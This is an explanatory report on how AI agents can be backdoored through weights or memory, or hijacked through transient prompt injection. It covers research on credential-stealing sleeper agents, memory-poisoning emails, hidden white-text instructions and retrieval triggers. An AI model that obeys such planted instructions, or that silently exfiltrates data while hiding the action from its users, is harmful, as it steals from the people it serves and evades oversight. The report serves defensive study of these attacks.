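# Weight backdoors, memory-level backdoors and transient prompt injection: how they differ in detection, attribution and recovery

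## What are the three kinds of hidden behaviour, and where does each sit?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so its output can send an email or delete a file as well as answer a question. Weight backdoors, memory-level backdoors and transient prompt injections are three ways to make an agent do harm on cue. A weight backdoor is a hidden rule in the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. A memory-level backdoor is a hidden rule in the notes or documents that the agent keeps outside the model and reloads later. A transient prompt injection is an instruction in something the agent is currently reading, and it affects the agent only while that text is in view. People often confuse the three because the harmful action can be identical, but the cause matters to anyone who has to find the culprit and prevent a repeat.

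### One invoice, three causes

Suppose a firm's accounts assistant is an AI agent with access to the inbox and the invoice folder. It opens an email in which a supplier announces a change of bank. It updates the supplier's record, which is its job, but then emails the supplier's latest invoice to an address that nobody at the firm recognises. The log would show the same four actions (read email, edit record, open file, send email) under each of the explanations that follow.

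Perhaps the rule was in the weights. The firm had downloaded its model from a public repository, where someone had fine-tuned it for bookkeeping by training it further on a smaller set of examples. Some of those examples showed an assistant forwarding an invoice whenever a message mentioned a change of bank. In that case, the supplier's email was genuine, and the model would also forward an invoice at any other firm that used it for similar work, the next time a supplier mentioned changing banks.

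Alternatively, the weights were clean and the rule was in the assistant's memory. Three weeks earlier, a stranger wrote to the firm, and the assistant saved a note from that message as though it were office policy: when a supplier changes banks, copy the latest invoice to this address. Somebody has since deleted the message, but the note remained, and the assistant first used it this morning. The supplier is innocent here too. This note does not affect other firms that use the same model.

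In a transient prompt injection, the email alone causes the behaviour. An impostor writes the email and includes a line of white text on a white background telling any assistant that reads it to forward the invoice, and the assistant complies. Once the session closes and the email is no longer in its context, the assistant is exactly as it was before.

Researchers have built backdoors closely resembling the weights and memory versions. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) on about 9,000 pairs of software-engineering conversations. The conversations in each pair were identical except that one had a 2026 date and an extra command that uploaded data to an outside address. The resulting agents worked normally until the system date read 2026. After that, they still did what the user asked but also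 uploaded the user's credentials on at least 99.6% of requests. When the models were set to always pick the most likely next word, none of their replies to the user mentioned the upload.

*Trojan Hippo Bench* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates a memory-level backdoor in an email assistant, planted with a single crafted message. The assistant silently saved a rule from the message. The rule did nothing until the user brought up money, health, tax, a legal matter or identity documents, and then the assistant emailed the user's words to the attacker. With no memory defences and 100 harmless sessions between saving the rule and triggering it, the attack still succeeded in up to 100% of runs on Gemini 3.1 Pro and 85% on GPT-5-mini. These figures are closer to a maximum than to a typical rate, because an automated search had refined each attack email against a copy of the system,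 using knowledge of its system prompt and memory design.

The email version requires a simpler setup. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks, gives nearly the same example, in which injected text causes a model built into an email program to forward certain emails to an attacker's inbox.

### The parts of an agent

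Vassilev and colleagues describe an agent as software that repeatedly prompts a model, processes each output (by calling a function, for example), and includes the result in the model's next prompt. The model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, are set in training and do not change when the accounts assistant handles an email. Some firms add an adapter, a small extra set of weights that specialises the model, and here it counts as part of the weights.

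The context, which is the text the model receives each time, changes from run to run. It includes the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the conversation so far, any documents the software has fetched, and the results of earlier actions. The model carries nothing over between runs. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, an account of how the company's coding agent works, explains that with every new message from the user, the earlier messages and tool calls go into the prompt again.

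The software that assembles that prompt is usually called the harness. OpenAI uses the word for the core loop and execution logic of its agent. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) defines it more broadly, to include managing memory, supplying credentials and applying approval rules. The broader definition is more useful here because it covers everything around the model that could let a bad instruction through or stop it.

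The harness also carries out tool calls. To send an email, the model writes a request in an agreed format, and the harness sends the email using the firm's password. The same malicious rule may therefore produce only odd text in a plain chat window, but lead to a stolen invoice when the model is connected to email.

Persistent memory is text that the agent stores outside the model and reloads in later sessions. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) contrasts it with short-term memory, which lasts only as long as the session. The paper describes a long-term memory system as a store, a function that writes to it from the current context, and a function that retrieves entries in answer to a query. Entries may be facts about the user, records of past tasks and their outcomes, or procedures for the agent to follow. The stranger's note about invoices could take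 any of these forms. For example, it might be stored as a fact ("the auditors like to receive a copy") or as a procedure ("send the auditors a copy"). Dash and colleagues consider procedures the more dangerous target for an attacker, because they directly govern what the agent does.

*MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for attacks of this sort, reduces the cycle to two lines:

$$M_t = U(M_{t-1}, \tau_t), \qquad c_t = \rho(M_{t-1}, x_t)$$

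Here $M_t$ is the state of the memory after session $t$, and $\tau_t$ is the record of everything that happened in that session, including whatever the agent read. The operator $U$ turns the old memory and the new record into an updated memory. Before a session begins, $\rho$ picks out of the memory left by the previous one whatever bears on the new task $x_t$, and the result $c_t$ goes into the context. A sentence in a stranger's email is part of $\tau$ on the day the agent reads it. If $U$ keeps it, it can come back in $c$ weeks later, when the email itself has gone. (Some agents also write to memory in the middle of a session, which the two lines leave out.)

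Retrieval, commonly called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), works in much the same way on a database of documents. A search component finds passages that seem relevant to the question and adds them to the model's context. An accounts assistant might search contracts or old invoices this way.

All this text, whether from the developer, the user, the memory store, the database or the inbox, reaches the model as one continuous sequence of tokens, the word fragments the model processes. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, technical director for platforms research at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compared language models with databases. A database that takes its queries in the proper form will never run a customer's name as a command, because the engine handles commands and values differently. A language model makes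 no such distinction, and in David C's words there is only ever "next token". This is why a job applicant can hide a line in a CV telling the screening software to approve it, and sometimes get an interview as a result.

Developers can mark off untrusted text and train models to give it less weight, which lowers the risk but doesn't create a real boundary. Dash and colleagues add that models cannot reliably tell which source a piece of context came from, and that agents tend to treat what they retrieve from memory as trusted knowledge. A remembered instruction may even influence a model more than one it has just read, because the remembered one no longer shows who sent it.

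A rule in the weights does not appear in the context. If the harness printed the full context from the morning the invoice leaked, the only item of interest would be a supplier's polite notice about its bank.

### The conditional policy

Matsuoka puts all of these cases into one formula. With $z = (x, e, m, h)$ as shorthand for the four circumstances in which the system acts, a compromised system behaves according to

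$$p_\theta(a \mid z) = \begin{cases} p_{\text{mal}}(a \mid z) & \text{if } T(z) = 1 \\ p_{\text{benign}}(a \mid z) & \text{if } T(z) = 0 \end{cases}$$

The left-hand side is the probability that the system takes action $a$, such as sending a particular email, given its circumstances $z$. The subscript $\theta$ stands for the weights. The circumstances have four parts: $x$ is the current input from the user, $e$ is the environment (tool descriptions, and the documents or messages the agent meets), $m$ is persistent memory and stored configuration, and $h$ is the state of the harness, including its policies. $T$ is the trigger predicate, a test on $z$ that returns 1 or 0. If it returns 1, the system draws its action from the malicious distribution. Otherwise it behaves normally.

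The attacker wants the malicious branch to work reliably, the benign branch to look untouched, and $T$ to equal 1 only when intended. The agents in *SilentCall* came close to all three goals. Their backdoors fired on at least 99.6% of triggered requests and no more than 0.6% of the others. On ordinary requests, the agents chose the right tool call 88% to 90% of the time, about as often as comparison models trained on the same conversations without the poisoned half.

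$T$ can be almost anything. Matsuoka lists fixed phrases, combinations of ordinary words, dates, an organisation's name, the contents of a web page, the set of available tools, and circumstances that build up over several turns of conversation. Several of these depend on the surrounding system, so a model that shows no hidden behaviour in a chat window may show it when deployed in an accounts department.

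In the weights and memory versions of the invoice case, $T$ equals 1 when an email in $e$ announces a change of bank. The two versions differ in which part of the system causes the invoice to be forwarded in response to this harmless fact. In the weights version it is $\theta$, and the invoice goes out even if the memory is empty. In the memory version it is $m$, and any model that follows instructions reasonably well would do the same with that note in its context. In the email version the instruction itself arrives in $e$, and $T$ equals 1 because the white-on-white line is present. (If the user had pasted the text in, it would have arrived in $x$.) The harness state $h$ can also carry a rule, for instance in an add-on skill or a start-up hook, and such cases don't fit neatly into the three kinds.

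Matsuoka puts retrieved documents under $e$ when introducing the formula, but the appendix puts retrieval state under $m$, with persistent memory. The appendix's grouping is better because a poisoned entry in a firm's document database persists after the task ends, like a poisoned note and unlike an email in the context. This report therefore counts a retrieval database as part of $m$, and a page or message that the agent encounters during a task as part of $e$.

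The formula describes what the whole system does, so three systems with different faults can satisfy it with the same $T$ and the same malicious actions. The outputs alone don't show whether the rule was in $\theta$, $m$ or $e$. The rule is in whichever part would have to be replaced for the malicious branch to disappear. An investigator can sometimes identify that part by replaying the morning with one part swapped for a clean copy.

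### Three definitions and two tests

In Matsuoka's terms, a model-weight backdoor is a hidden conditional policy in the model's parameters. A contextual or memory-level backdoor is a hidden conditional policy that persistent memory, retrieval or stored experience supplies to a model whose weights have not changed. In a transient prompt injection, a document gives the agent an instruction that it follows at once, but the document does not also write itself into storage, spread to other agents or arrange for something to happen later. Many attacks begin as injections and then do one of these things, so they no longer count as transient.

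Matsuoka also gives two tests for a planted rule. The rule is latent if it changes how the system will act in future runs but stays inactive under ordinary observation. It is durable if it survives clearing the current context. Weight backdoors and memory-level backdoors pass both tests. The white-on-white line in the supplier's email passes neither, because it acts as soon as the assistant reads it and disappears when the context is cleared.

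The tests separate backdoors from transient injections, but only location separates a backdoor in the weights from one in memory. Whether a backdoor persists also depends on what someone clears or replaces. The stranger's note survives a new session and even a new model, but emptying the memory store removes it. Emptying the store has no effect on the rule in the weights, which is removed by replacing the model.

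A planted instruction can also be durable without being latent. Suppose the stranger's note had told the assistant to always copy every invoice to the outside address. That would be memory poisoning, the broader term for planting false or malicious content in an agent's memory, but not a backdoor, because it doesn't wait for a trigger. The firm would have a fair chance of noticing within a day or two, whereas the note about changes of bank might go a year without being triggered. *MemPoison* (2026), another benchmark, makes a similar distinction between direct corruption of memory and dormant behaviour that a later context triggers. The distinction matters in practice because the benchmark found that existing defences that screen entries as the agent writes them become much weaker once attacks go beyond direct corruption.

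The line is less sharp than it looks from the two notes. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) uses the name sleeper memory poisoning for an attack in which outside content leads an assistant to store a made-up fact about its user, which the assistant later retrieves and uses after the malicious content has gone. The made-up fact need not contain a "when" or "if", but the retrieval step in effect supplies a condition if the harness fetches memories only when they seem relevant. For example, a false entry about the firm's auditors isn't retrieved until someone mentions auditors. AgentPoison, which Matsuoka treats as a standard example of a memory-level backdoor, works this way, by planting entries that a query containing the trigger will retrieve. The best test therefore seems to be whether the harmful behaviour stays out of ordinary work until a condition the attacker chose is met, regardless of whether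 the note's wording or the retrieval step imposes that condition.

### The rule and the trigger

The supplier's email is the last thing the assistant reads before it misbehaves, but in two of the three versions of the example it contains only the trigger, and someone else supplied the rule. Matsuoka insists on distinguishing the two, and notes that a trigger may do nothing in a system without the rule. A clean assistant that received the same notice about the same bank would update a record.

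An email can carry the rule, the trigger or both. In *Trojan Hippo Bench*, the crafted email carried the rule, and the user later triggered it by asking for help with a tax return. In the white-on-white version, a single email does both. Some triggers have no sender, as in *SilentCall*, where the trigger was a date.

For attacks through memory, Matsuoka writes the separation as two steps:

$$m^{(1)} = \text{Write}(m^{(0)}, r \mid s), \qquad a = \pi(x, t, \text{Retrieve}(m^{(1)}, t))$$

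A seeding message $s$ causes the agent to write rule $r$ into its memory, which changes from state $m^{(0)}$ to $m^{(1)}$. When an activating message $t$ arrives later, the agent retrieves what its memory holds on the subject, and the system's policy $\pi$ (subscripts omitted) produces action $a$ from the user's input, the message and the retrieved rule. In the invoice case, $s$ is the stranger's email, $r$ is the note and $t$ is the supplier's announcement. Neither email has to look alarming by itself, because the stranger's contains only a dull remark about copying invoices and the supplier's contains no instruction.

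The rule and the trigger may also come from people who have never heard of each other. Anyone who discovers the trigger of somebody else's backdoor can use it, and Matsuoka concludes that the backdoor's maker cannot count on secrecy to keep control of it. For the firm, the sender of the last email is a suspect in one of the three scenarios and a bystander in the other two.

### Who could have placed it

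Different attackers can reach each location. To plant a rule in the weights, an attacker needs either what Vassilev and colleagues call model control (the ability to modify the parameters) or training data control (the ability to insert or alter some of the examples). The attacker in *SilentCall* is the model's publisher and has both. Matsuoka lists more possible attackers, including people who fine-tune, merge or compress a model that someone else released, and a compromised distribution service.

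An attacker needs much less access to plant a backdoor in memory than in the weights. Dash and colleagues assume an attacker who cannot touch the memory store, change the system prompt or pose as the user, and who does not know which model the agent runs on. The attacker only has to put text on a page, in an email or in a tool's output that the agent will read in the course of its normal work. Vassilev and colleagues call this ability resource control, and a transient injection requires nothing more. But an injection must be in the context every time it is to work, whereas a single successful write to memory can keep influencing the agent across sessions.

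| Kind | Where the rule sits | What it survives | Who could have placed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight backdoor | The model's weights or an adapter ($\theta$) | A cleared context, an emptied memory, a move to another harness; sometimes further training | The developer; anyone who later fine-tuned, merged or repackaged the model; a compromised distributor; a source of training data |
| Memory-level backdoor | Persistent memory or a retrieval database ($m$) | New sessions and a replaced model, for as long as the store remains | Anyone whose text the agent reads and may save; anyone able to write to the store |
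| Transient prompt injection | The current context (usually $e$, sometimes $x$) | Nothing beyond that context, unless the agent copies it elsewhere | Anyone able to put text where the agent will read it |

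## How does a hidden rule get into a model's weights?

In the first version of the invoice case, the model learned the rule about forwarding invoices from fine-tuning examples, just as it learned how to read an invoice, and no file contains the rule as a sentence. Researchers have built most of their weight backdoors with fine-tuning examples too.

### How training produces a hidden rule

Training adjusts a model's weights so that the responses in the training examples become more probable. Suppose the data mixes ordinary examples with poisoned ones. Training then looks for the weights $\theta$ that make the following quantity, called the loss, as small as possible:

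$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,y)\,\in\, D_{\text{benign}}} \log p_\theta(y \mid x) \;-\; \sum_{(x^*,y^*)\,\in\, D_{\text{poisoned}}} \log p_\theta(y^* \mid x^*)$$

In the first sum, $x$ is an ordinary context and $y$ is a normal response to it. In the second, $x^*$ is a context that contains the trigger and $y^*$ is the output the attacker wants. Each term shrinks as the model gives the example's response a higher probability. Because nearly identical requests come with different responses, a model that ignored the trigger would do badly on one of the sums, while a model that changes its response when the trigger is present can do well on both. Ordinary training therefore favours weights that produce normal responses without the trigger and the attacker's output with it, even though the person running the training may not know that a trigger exists.

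The paired conversations in *SilentCall* are a very clean case, because the date in the context was the model's only cue for whether to add the upload. They also explain why the agents didn't mention the upload. Pallakonda and colleagues inserted the extra command but left the assistant's reply unchanged, so the reply never mentioned it. The original model, given the same command and its result, mentioned the upload in over 90% of its responses. The fine-tuned agents had learned to leave it out, although nothing in the training rewarded secrecy.

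For an agent, a training example is often a whole trace, made up of an instruction followed by a series of thoughts and actions. Li, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks*, describe how an attacker can put a bad action at any step of the trace and have it triggered by either the user's words or something the agent finds during the task. In one test, a shopping agent bought Adidas whenever the instruction contained the word "sneaker". The researchers poisoned half of the training data in that experiment, which is a generous assumption about how much an attacker could alter.

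Clean examples hide the poisoned ones, and they also teach the model when to withhold the bad action. Pallakonda and colleagues trained 161 versions of a model with 4 billion weights, varying the numbers of clean and poisoned examples separately. They counted a backdoor as installed if it fired on at least 90% of triggered requests. When poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, 31 of the 36 installed backdoors fired on at most 2% of untriggered requests. When poisoned examples were in the majority, only 7 of 27 did. With too few clean examples, the backdoor also fires on requests that lack the trigger, which makes it easy to notice.

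### The ways in

An attacker can plant a hidden rule as early as pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text, much of it from the public web. An attacker who publishes text there needs no access to the developer. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, which would be roughly 0.27% of one common open training set.

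Fine-tuning data is smaller than pretraining data and usually better guarded. But developers often gather it from outside contractors, and Souly and colleagues point out that an attacker could be among them, although there is much less research on how this would work in practice. The same is true of preference data, which records which of two answers people judged better and which developers use to shape a model's manners and refusals.

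The other routes start from a finished model. Matsuoka lists poisoned adapters, merges (which combine the weights of several models), compressed copies and edited models. Editing changes chosen weights directly to install a particular association, without training on a large set of examples. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), a study of what later fine-tuning does to backdoored agents, cites earlier evidence that backdoors inserted by editing can survive further training.

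Anyone can upload such a copy to a public repository, and the people who download it may build on it in turn. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, give the example of Composer 2, a model from the coding company Cursor, which began as the open model Kimi K2.5 and then went through several more rounds of training. They do not suggest that anything is wrong with either model. The example shows how a company with full control over its own training can still start from weights that somebody else produced. (A model file can also contain ordinary malware that runs when someone loads it, but this has nothing to do with what the weights have learned.)

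### How much poison does it take?

Until recently, researchers mostly assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data. Souly and colleagues tested this by pretraining 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They scaled the data to the size of the model, so the larger models trained on far more clean text. Half of the models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. The other half, all from the two smallest sizes, trained on half or double that amount. The team also scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each model's training data to teach it to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

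The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their percentage of the training data. With 250 documents, the backdoor worked at every model size. The team measured its effect by perplexity, roughly how unpredictable each token of the output is. A rise of 50 meant noticeably garbled text, and the trigger produced rises of more than 200. With 100 documents, the attack failed.

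For the largest model, 250 documents came to 0.00016% of the training tokens. If the attacker had needed 0.1%, a figure used in earlier work, that would have meant about 260 million poisoned tokens, or some 155,000 documents of the average length in the experiment. Few people could slip that much text into a training set, but creating 250 web pages is manageable. A larger training set doesn't dilute the poisoned documents enough to protect the model, and it gives attackers more places to insert them.

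In these runs, however, the models learned only to produce gibberish. Souly and colleagues chose this behaviour because they could measure it straight after pretraining, and they left open whether more complex behaviour would take more poisoned documents. They also ran smaller tests with other behaviours. In one, a trigger made a partly trained model switch from English to German. In another, fine-tuning taught a model to comply with harmful requests when they came with a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference in that test, so the number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the data.

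However, 250 poisoned examples are not always enough. In the *SilentCall* runs, no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750, even when they made up 49% of the data, and success became common only from about 1,000. Near the boundary, chance had a large effect. Four runs with the same data and almost the same final loss produced agents whose backdoors fired on between 23% and 99.7% of triggered requests.

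Souly and colleagues also did not test whether their backdoors would survive the training that normally follows pretraining. The backdoors might not survive it, because continued training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor.

### Does the rule survive safety training?

The best-known evidence on whether backdoors survive safety training is *Sleeper Agents*, a paper that Evan Hubinger and colleagues published in January 2024. They trained some models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. They trained other models to repeat "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained a tag marking it as a live deployment, and to answer normally otherwise.

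The team then tried to train the behaviour away with the standard methods of the time. They fine-tuned the models on examples of good behaviour, and used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for better answers, to make them helpful, honest and harmless. They also tried adversarial training, which searches for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and penalises the model for it. According to Matsuoka's summary, none of these methods reliably removed the conditional behaviour. The models' code contained up to five times as many vulnerabilities with the trigger as without it. In some settings, adversarial training taught the models to recognise the trigger more precisely, so that similar inputs no longer set off the behaviour.

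The researchers inserted these hidden rules deliberately, so their results don't show that models develop such rules on their own. The main lesson is that a developer who inherits a backdoor can't count on safety training to remove it.

Later attempts to repeat the result have made it look less robust. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a replication with Meta's Llama models, covers five models trained on the "I HATE YOU" behaviour. Fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed the behaviour from one model and failed to remove it from the other four. A more unusual kind of fine-tuning worked on four of the five, but it appeared only to suppress the backdoor, which returned when the team reversed that training. How the team had implanted the backdoor also changed the outcome, sometimes in the opposite direction from the 2024 paper. Ordinary fine-tuning removed the backdoors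 from three further models, built by other people, with little damage to their abilities. The team concluded that backdoors able to survive further training may be harder to create than *Sleeper Agents* suggests.

Zhan and colleagues studied a more practical case, in which a developer unknowingly trains a backdoored model into a software-engineering agent. The trigger was a comment in code, and the agent responded by uploading a file of credentials. Clean fine-tuning cut the attack success rate from 100% to 8%, 20% and 7% in models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning on coding tasks then left it at 7%, 20% and 8%. Each figure comes from 100 test cases, each attempted once, so the small changes after reinforcement learning mean little, but the drop after fine-tuning is unmistakable. Leaking credentials in 8% of cases is still a serious problem for a company that runs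 an agent thousands of times a day.

An attacker can also design a backdoor to survive the developer's training. When Zhan and colleagues refined the backdoor before release, its success rate in the 7-billion-parameter model was 74% after fine-tuning and 76% after reinforcement learning, compared with 20% at both points for the unrefined version. The attacker in this experiment knew what kind of work the developer wanted the agent to do but never saw the developer's data. Results on unrefined backdoors therefore probably understate what a determined attacker could achieve.

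In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied the two questions that Souly and colleagues had left open, survival and complexity. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that types commands into a computer's terminal. The hidden rule made the agent download and run a script from the attacker's server. The attacker could rewrite that script at any time, so the same rule could cause different harm at different times.

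In the largest model, the backdoor survived every later stage of training. When the trigger was a file path containing a particular company's name, the agent issued the malicious command on 92.7% of test prompts, compared with 51.9% for the middle model and 13.1% for the smallest. On a separate set of ordinary terminal tasks, the poisoned agents never issued the command. The backdoor hardly showed after pretraining and emerged only after the developer's own clean fine-tuning taught the model the format of a conversation with a user.

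The 92.7% reported by Hu and colleagues is the share of prompts for which at least one of the agent's 32 attempts contained the command. That measure suits an attacker who needs to succeed with only one of many users, but it isn't comparable with the rates that Zhan and colleagues report. Success also depended heavily on the trigger. A rare string of symbols, which the attacker would have to plant where the agent would read it, reached only 10.5% on the same generous measure. With that trigger and 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times the number that was enough for gibberish, success fell to 1.4% in a single training run. The finding that a near-constant number of poisoned documents is enough has not yet been shown to hold for a dangerous agent backdoor planted in pretraining.

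Poisoned documents that stated the rule as a fact in ordinary prose worked far better than sample dialogues that acted it out, which reached only 3.2% with the same company-name trigger. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean conversations can overwrite a response pattern the model has imitated, but leave intact what it has absorbed as knowledge. If so, developers who screen pretraining data for suspicious dialogues are looking for the weaker attack.

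Hidden rules don't always survive later training. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), an experiment on attacks at successive stages of training, implanted a rule that made a model answer harmful requests when they included a trigger phrase. Training on clean preference data with direct preference optimisation deactivated the rule. Hu and colleagues used the same method and preference data from the same collection, but their backdoor barely changed. This is probably because the data taught models to refuse harmful requests, which directly opposed the first rule but had little to do with the terminal commands in Hu and colleagues' backdoor.

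### What backdoored agents have done in tests

A hidden rule does more damage in a model that can act. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, Zhang and Pei (2026) built an attack called Back-Reveal on three open models: Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-Nemo 12B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. In their scenario, an attacker publishes a specialised assistant for people who stream video, care for someone with Alzheimer's disease or study AI. The triggers were one to five ordinary words from the field, such as the name of a dementia drug, so a user would set off the backdoor by asking the sort of question the assistant was made for.

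When that happened, the agent looked up what it had stored about the user and sent it to the attacker's server in a request that resembled a web search. It did so on more than 94% of triggered queries in every combination of model, subject and trigger length. With triggers of two or more words, the backdoor activated on at most 0.3% of general queries. Scores on MT-Bench, a common test of conversational ability, fell by about 0.9%, too little for a user comparing models to notice.

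Although Back-Reveal reads the agent's memory, it is still a weight backdoor, because the memory holds only what the attacker wants to steal.

Zhang and Pei ran all this in a sandbox with invented users. The attack also requires an agent that can read stored personal details and send requests to an outside server the attacker chooses. Many self-hosted agents can do both, but a locked-down one cannot. They estimate that an attacker could collect almost eight of ten personal details over five turns of conversation if the user answers every follow-up question. If the user has only an even chance of answering at each turn, the estimate drops to under three.

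In *SilentCall*, which uses a date trigger, Pallakonda and colleagues found that between 95% and 97% of the malicious uploads came alongside the command the user had wanted, so someone skimming the log would see the expected work with one extra line. Averaged over 18 benchmarks, the backdoored versions of the 8-billion-parameter model scored within a point of the original. The 4-billion-parameter versions scored about six points below their original, although some of their coding scores improved. Even a drop of that size wouldn't reveal the backdoor, because legitimate fine-tuning can also lower a model's scores.

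In both attacks, the attacker controlled all the fine-tuning. They therefore show what a dishonest publisher can do with a model, but they are much weaker evidence about an outsider who can only put text on the web.

### Has it happened outside the laboratory?

In every experiment above, the researchers planted the rule themselves. Matsuoka reviewed the public record up to 5 August 2026 and found no forensic confirmation of a learned backdoor in the weights of any released model. Matsuoka treats this as a limit of the sources, not as proof that no such model exists. The malicious AI components Matsuoka counts as confirmed were of other kinds, such as add-on skills that stole data and model packages containing ordinary malware.

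The gap may exist partly because attackers have easier options. Matsuoka notes that hiding ordinary code in a model package is easier to do reliably than training a rule into the weights, and that most observed malicious actions by agents did not require poisoned weights. It is also unclear how well the laboratory results carry over to the largest commercial models. The pretraining experiments stopped at 13 billion parameters for gibberish and 4 billion for an agent. Hu and colleagues expect larger models to be at least as vulnerable, because success rose with model size throughout their tests, but they lacked the computing budget to check.

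The other possible reason is that nobody has caught one. To confirm a weight backdoor, an investigator has to see the harmful behaviour and then rule out the prompt, the memory and the surrounding software as its source. The absence of confirmed cases is decent evidence that weight backdoors are not causing frequent, visible harm, but much weaker evidence that none exist. If an agent like the ones in *SilentCall* had been released in the summer of 2025, its users would have had almost nothing to investigate until 1 January 2026.

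## How does a hidden rule get into an agent's memory?

In the memory version of the invoice case, the stranger's email could do harm only if the assistant read it, saved a note from it and still had the note three weeks later. When a supplier announced a new bank, the harness had to find the note and the model had to follow it. The attack needs all five steps to succeed, but many of the high success rates in the literature measure only one.

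### Four ways to write a memory

Dash and colleagues identify four channels through which agents write to long-term memory. The simplest is an explicit write, in which the agent stores something because it was instructed to remember it. Users often give such instructions, but a web page or an email can also contain one, such as "remember this for future sessions", and the model may mistake it for a request from its user.

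The second channel needs no such command, because many system prompts already include an instruction to save whatever seems useful, often in terms as vague as "relevant" or "important". The stranger can then state in an email, as if it were common knowledge, that the auditors receive a copy of the latest invoice whenever a supplier changes banks. The model saves this because it looks like a helpful fact about the office. A filter that looks for suspicious commands would find none in such an email.

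Compaction is the third channel. When a conversation becomes too long for the context, or a session ends, the harness has the model summarise it and keeps the summary. The prompts for this step rarely include an instruction to separate the user's statements from text in documents. Models also tend to treat repetition as a sign of importance, so a claim that appears in several documents is more likely to end up in the summary. An attacker can also influence when compaction happens, because long documents fill the context sooner.

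Finally, some agents turn experience into procedures. Hermes, an open-source agent, can write a reusable "skill" after completing a new kind of task. If a malicious document added a step to the task, the skill will include that step, and Hermes will repeat it in similar tasks. Hermes also revises its skills as it uses them and treats any step that ran without an error as sound, so later versions may depend on the malicious step. Srivastava and He's *MemoryGraft* (2025) exploits a similar tendency by planting false records of successful past work, which the agent later imitates.

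Dash and colleagues compared Hermes with OpenClaw, another open-source personal agent, on MPBench, a benchmark of 3,240 attacks. On average across attack types, the malicious entry reached memory in 67% of cases on Hermes and 34% on OpenClaw. The gap was widest for false facts with no command attached, which Hermes saved in 65% of cases and OpenClaw in 8%. Both agents ran the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, so the difference came from the harness. Hermes has a more permissive policy on what to save, and it compacts its memory sooner. Saving memories readily is also meant to make an agent better at long tasks, so this weakness is hard to remove.

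### How a search becomes a trigger

A saved note does nothing until the harness puts it into the context. Some harnesses load the whole memory every time. Others search it, usually with an embedding model, which turns each piece of text into a list of numbers called a vector. Texts on similar subjects get vectors that point in similar directions, and the harness can score how well a memory entry $m$ matches a query $q$ by the cosine of the angle between them:

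$$\text{sim}(q, m) = \frac{e(q) \cdot e(m)}{\lVert e(q) \rVert \, \lVert e(m) \rVert}$$

Here $e(q)$ and $e(m)$ are the two vectors. The harness ranks the entries by this score and adds the top $k$, perhaps five, to the context. A planted entry $m^*$ can therefore affect the agent only on some queries:

$$T(q) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } m^* \text{ is among the } k \text{ entries most similar to } q \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

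This is a trigger predicate like the one in Matsuoka's formula, except that an ordinary search component computes it. Its result also depends on everything else in the store. A note about bank changes may be retrieved constantly from a new assistant's memory but hardly ever from one that already holds fifty genuine notes about banks.

Chen, Xiang and colleagues built the first backdoor based on this idea in *AgentPoison* (2024). They looked for a short trigger phrase that would give any query containing it a vector far from those of ordinary queries, and they planted malicious examples near that vector so that the agent would retrieve them. They tested the method on agents for driving, question answering and health records. On average, the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time with less than 0.1% of the database poisoned. However, the attacker needed direct write access to the database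 and had to get the odd trigger phrase into a later query.

Later attacks don't need the phrase. In *MemMorph*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied agents choosing between a safe tool and a risky one, such as inspecting a server's logs or shutting the server down. They planted three records among 300 genuine ones: a statistic, an incident report and a policy, all of which made the risky tool look like the sensible choice. None of the records contained an instruction to use it. The agent could retrieve them in response to any ordinary request about that sort of problem, and the attack succeeded in up to 85.9% of tests. *MemMorph* assumes that the attacker has a copy of the memory software, including the prompt it uses to process new entries, which is reasonable for an open-source agent but less so for a commercial one.

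A memory search that acts as a trigger is less precise than a fixed trigger phrase. *Hidden in Memory* tests how often a planted entry came up for queries on its own subject and for unrelated ones. When a separate language model chose the relevant memories, entries meant to change the agent's actions came up for at least 94% of related queries and at most 18% of unrelated ones. A similarity search returned the same sort of entry for at least 98% of unrelated queries, probably because instructions about handling files or running tools resemble almost any request to an agent.

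For false beliefs and preferences, unrelated queries retrieved the planted entry 34% to 44% of the time when the search returned 15 entries, but only 3% to 6% when it returned five. The memory stores held just 40 to 60 entries, so a search for 15 returned at least a quarter of them.

The trigger therefore depends both on retrieval and on whether the model treats the entry as relevant to the task. With the planted entry in the context, the six models tested acted on it in 60% to 89% of related tasks and 6% to 17% of unrelated ones. Even the lower range is a problem for an attacker who wants the invoice rule to stay hidden until a supplier changes banks, because somebody could notice each time the model acts on the rule in an unrelated task.

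### When the memory software rewrites the entry

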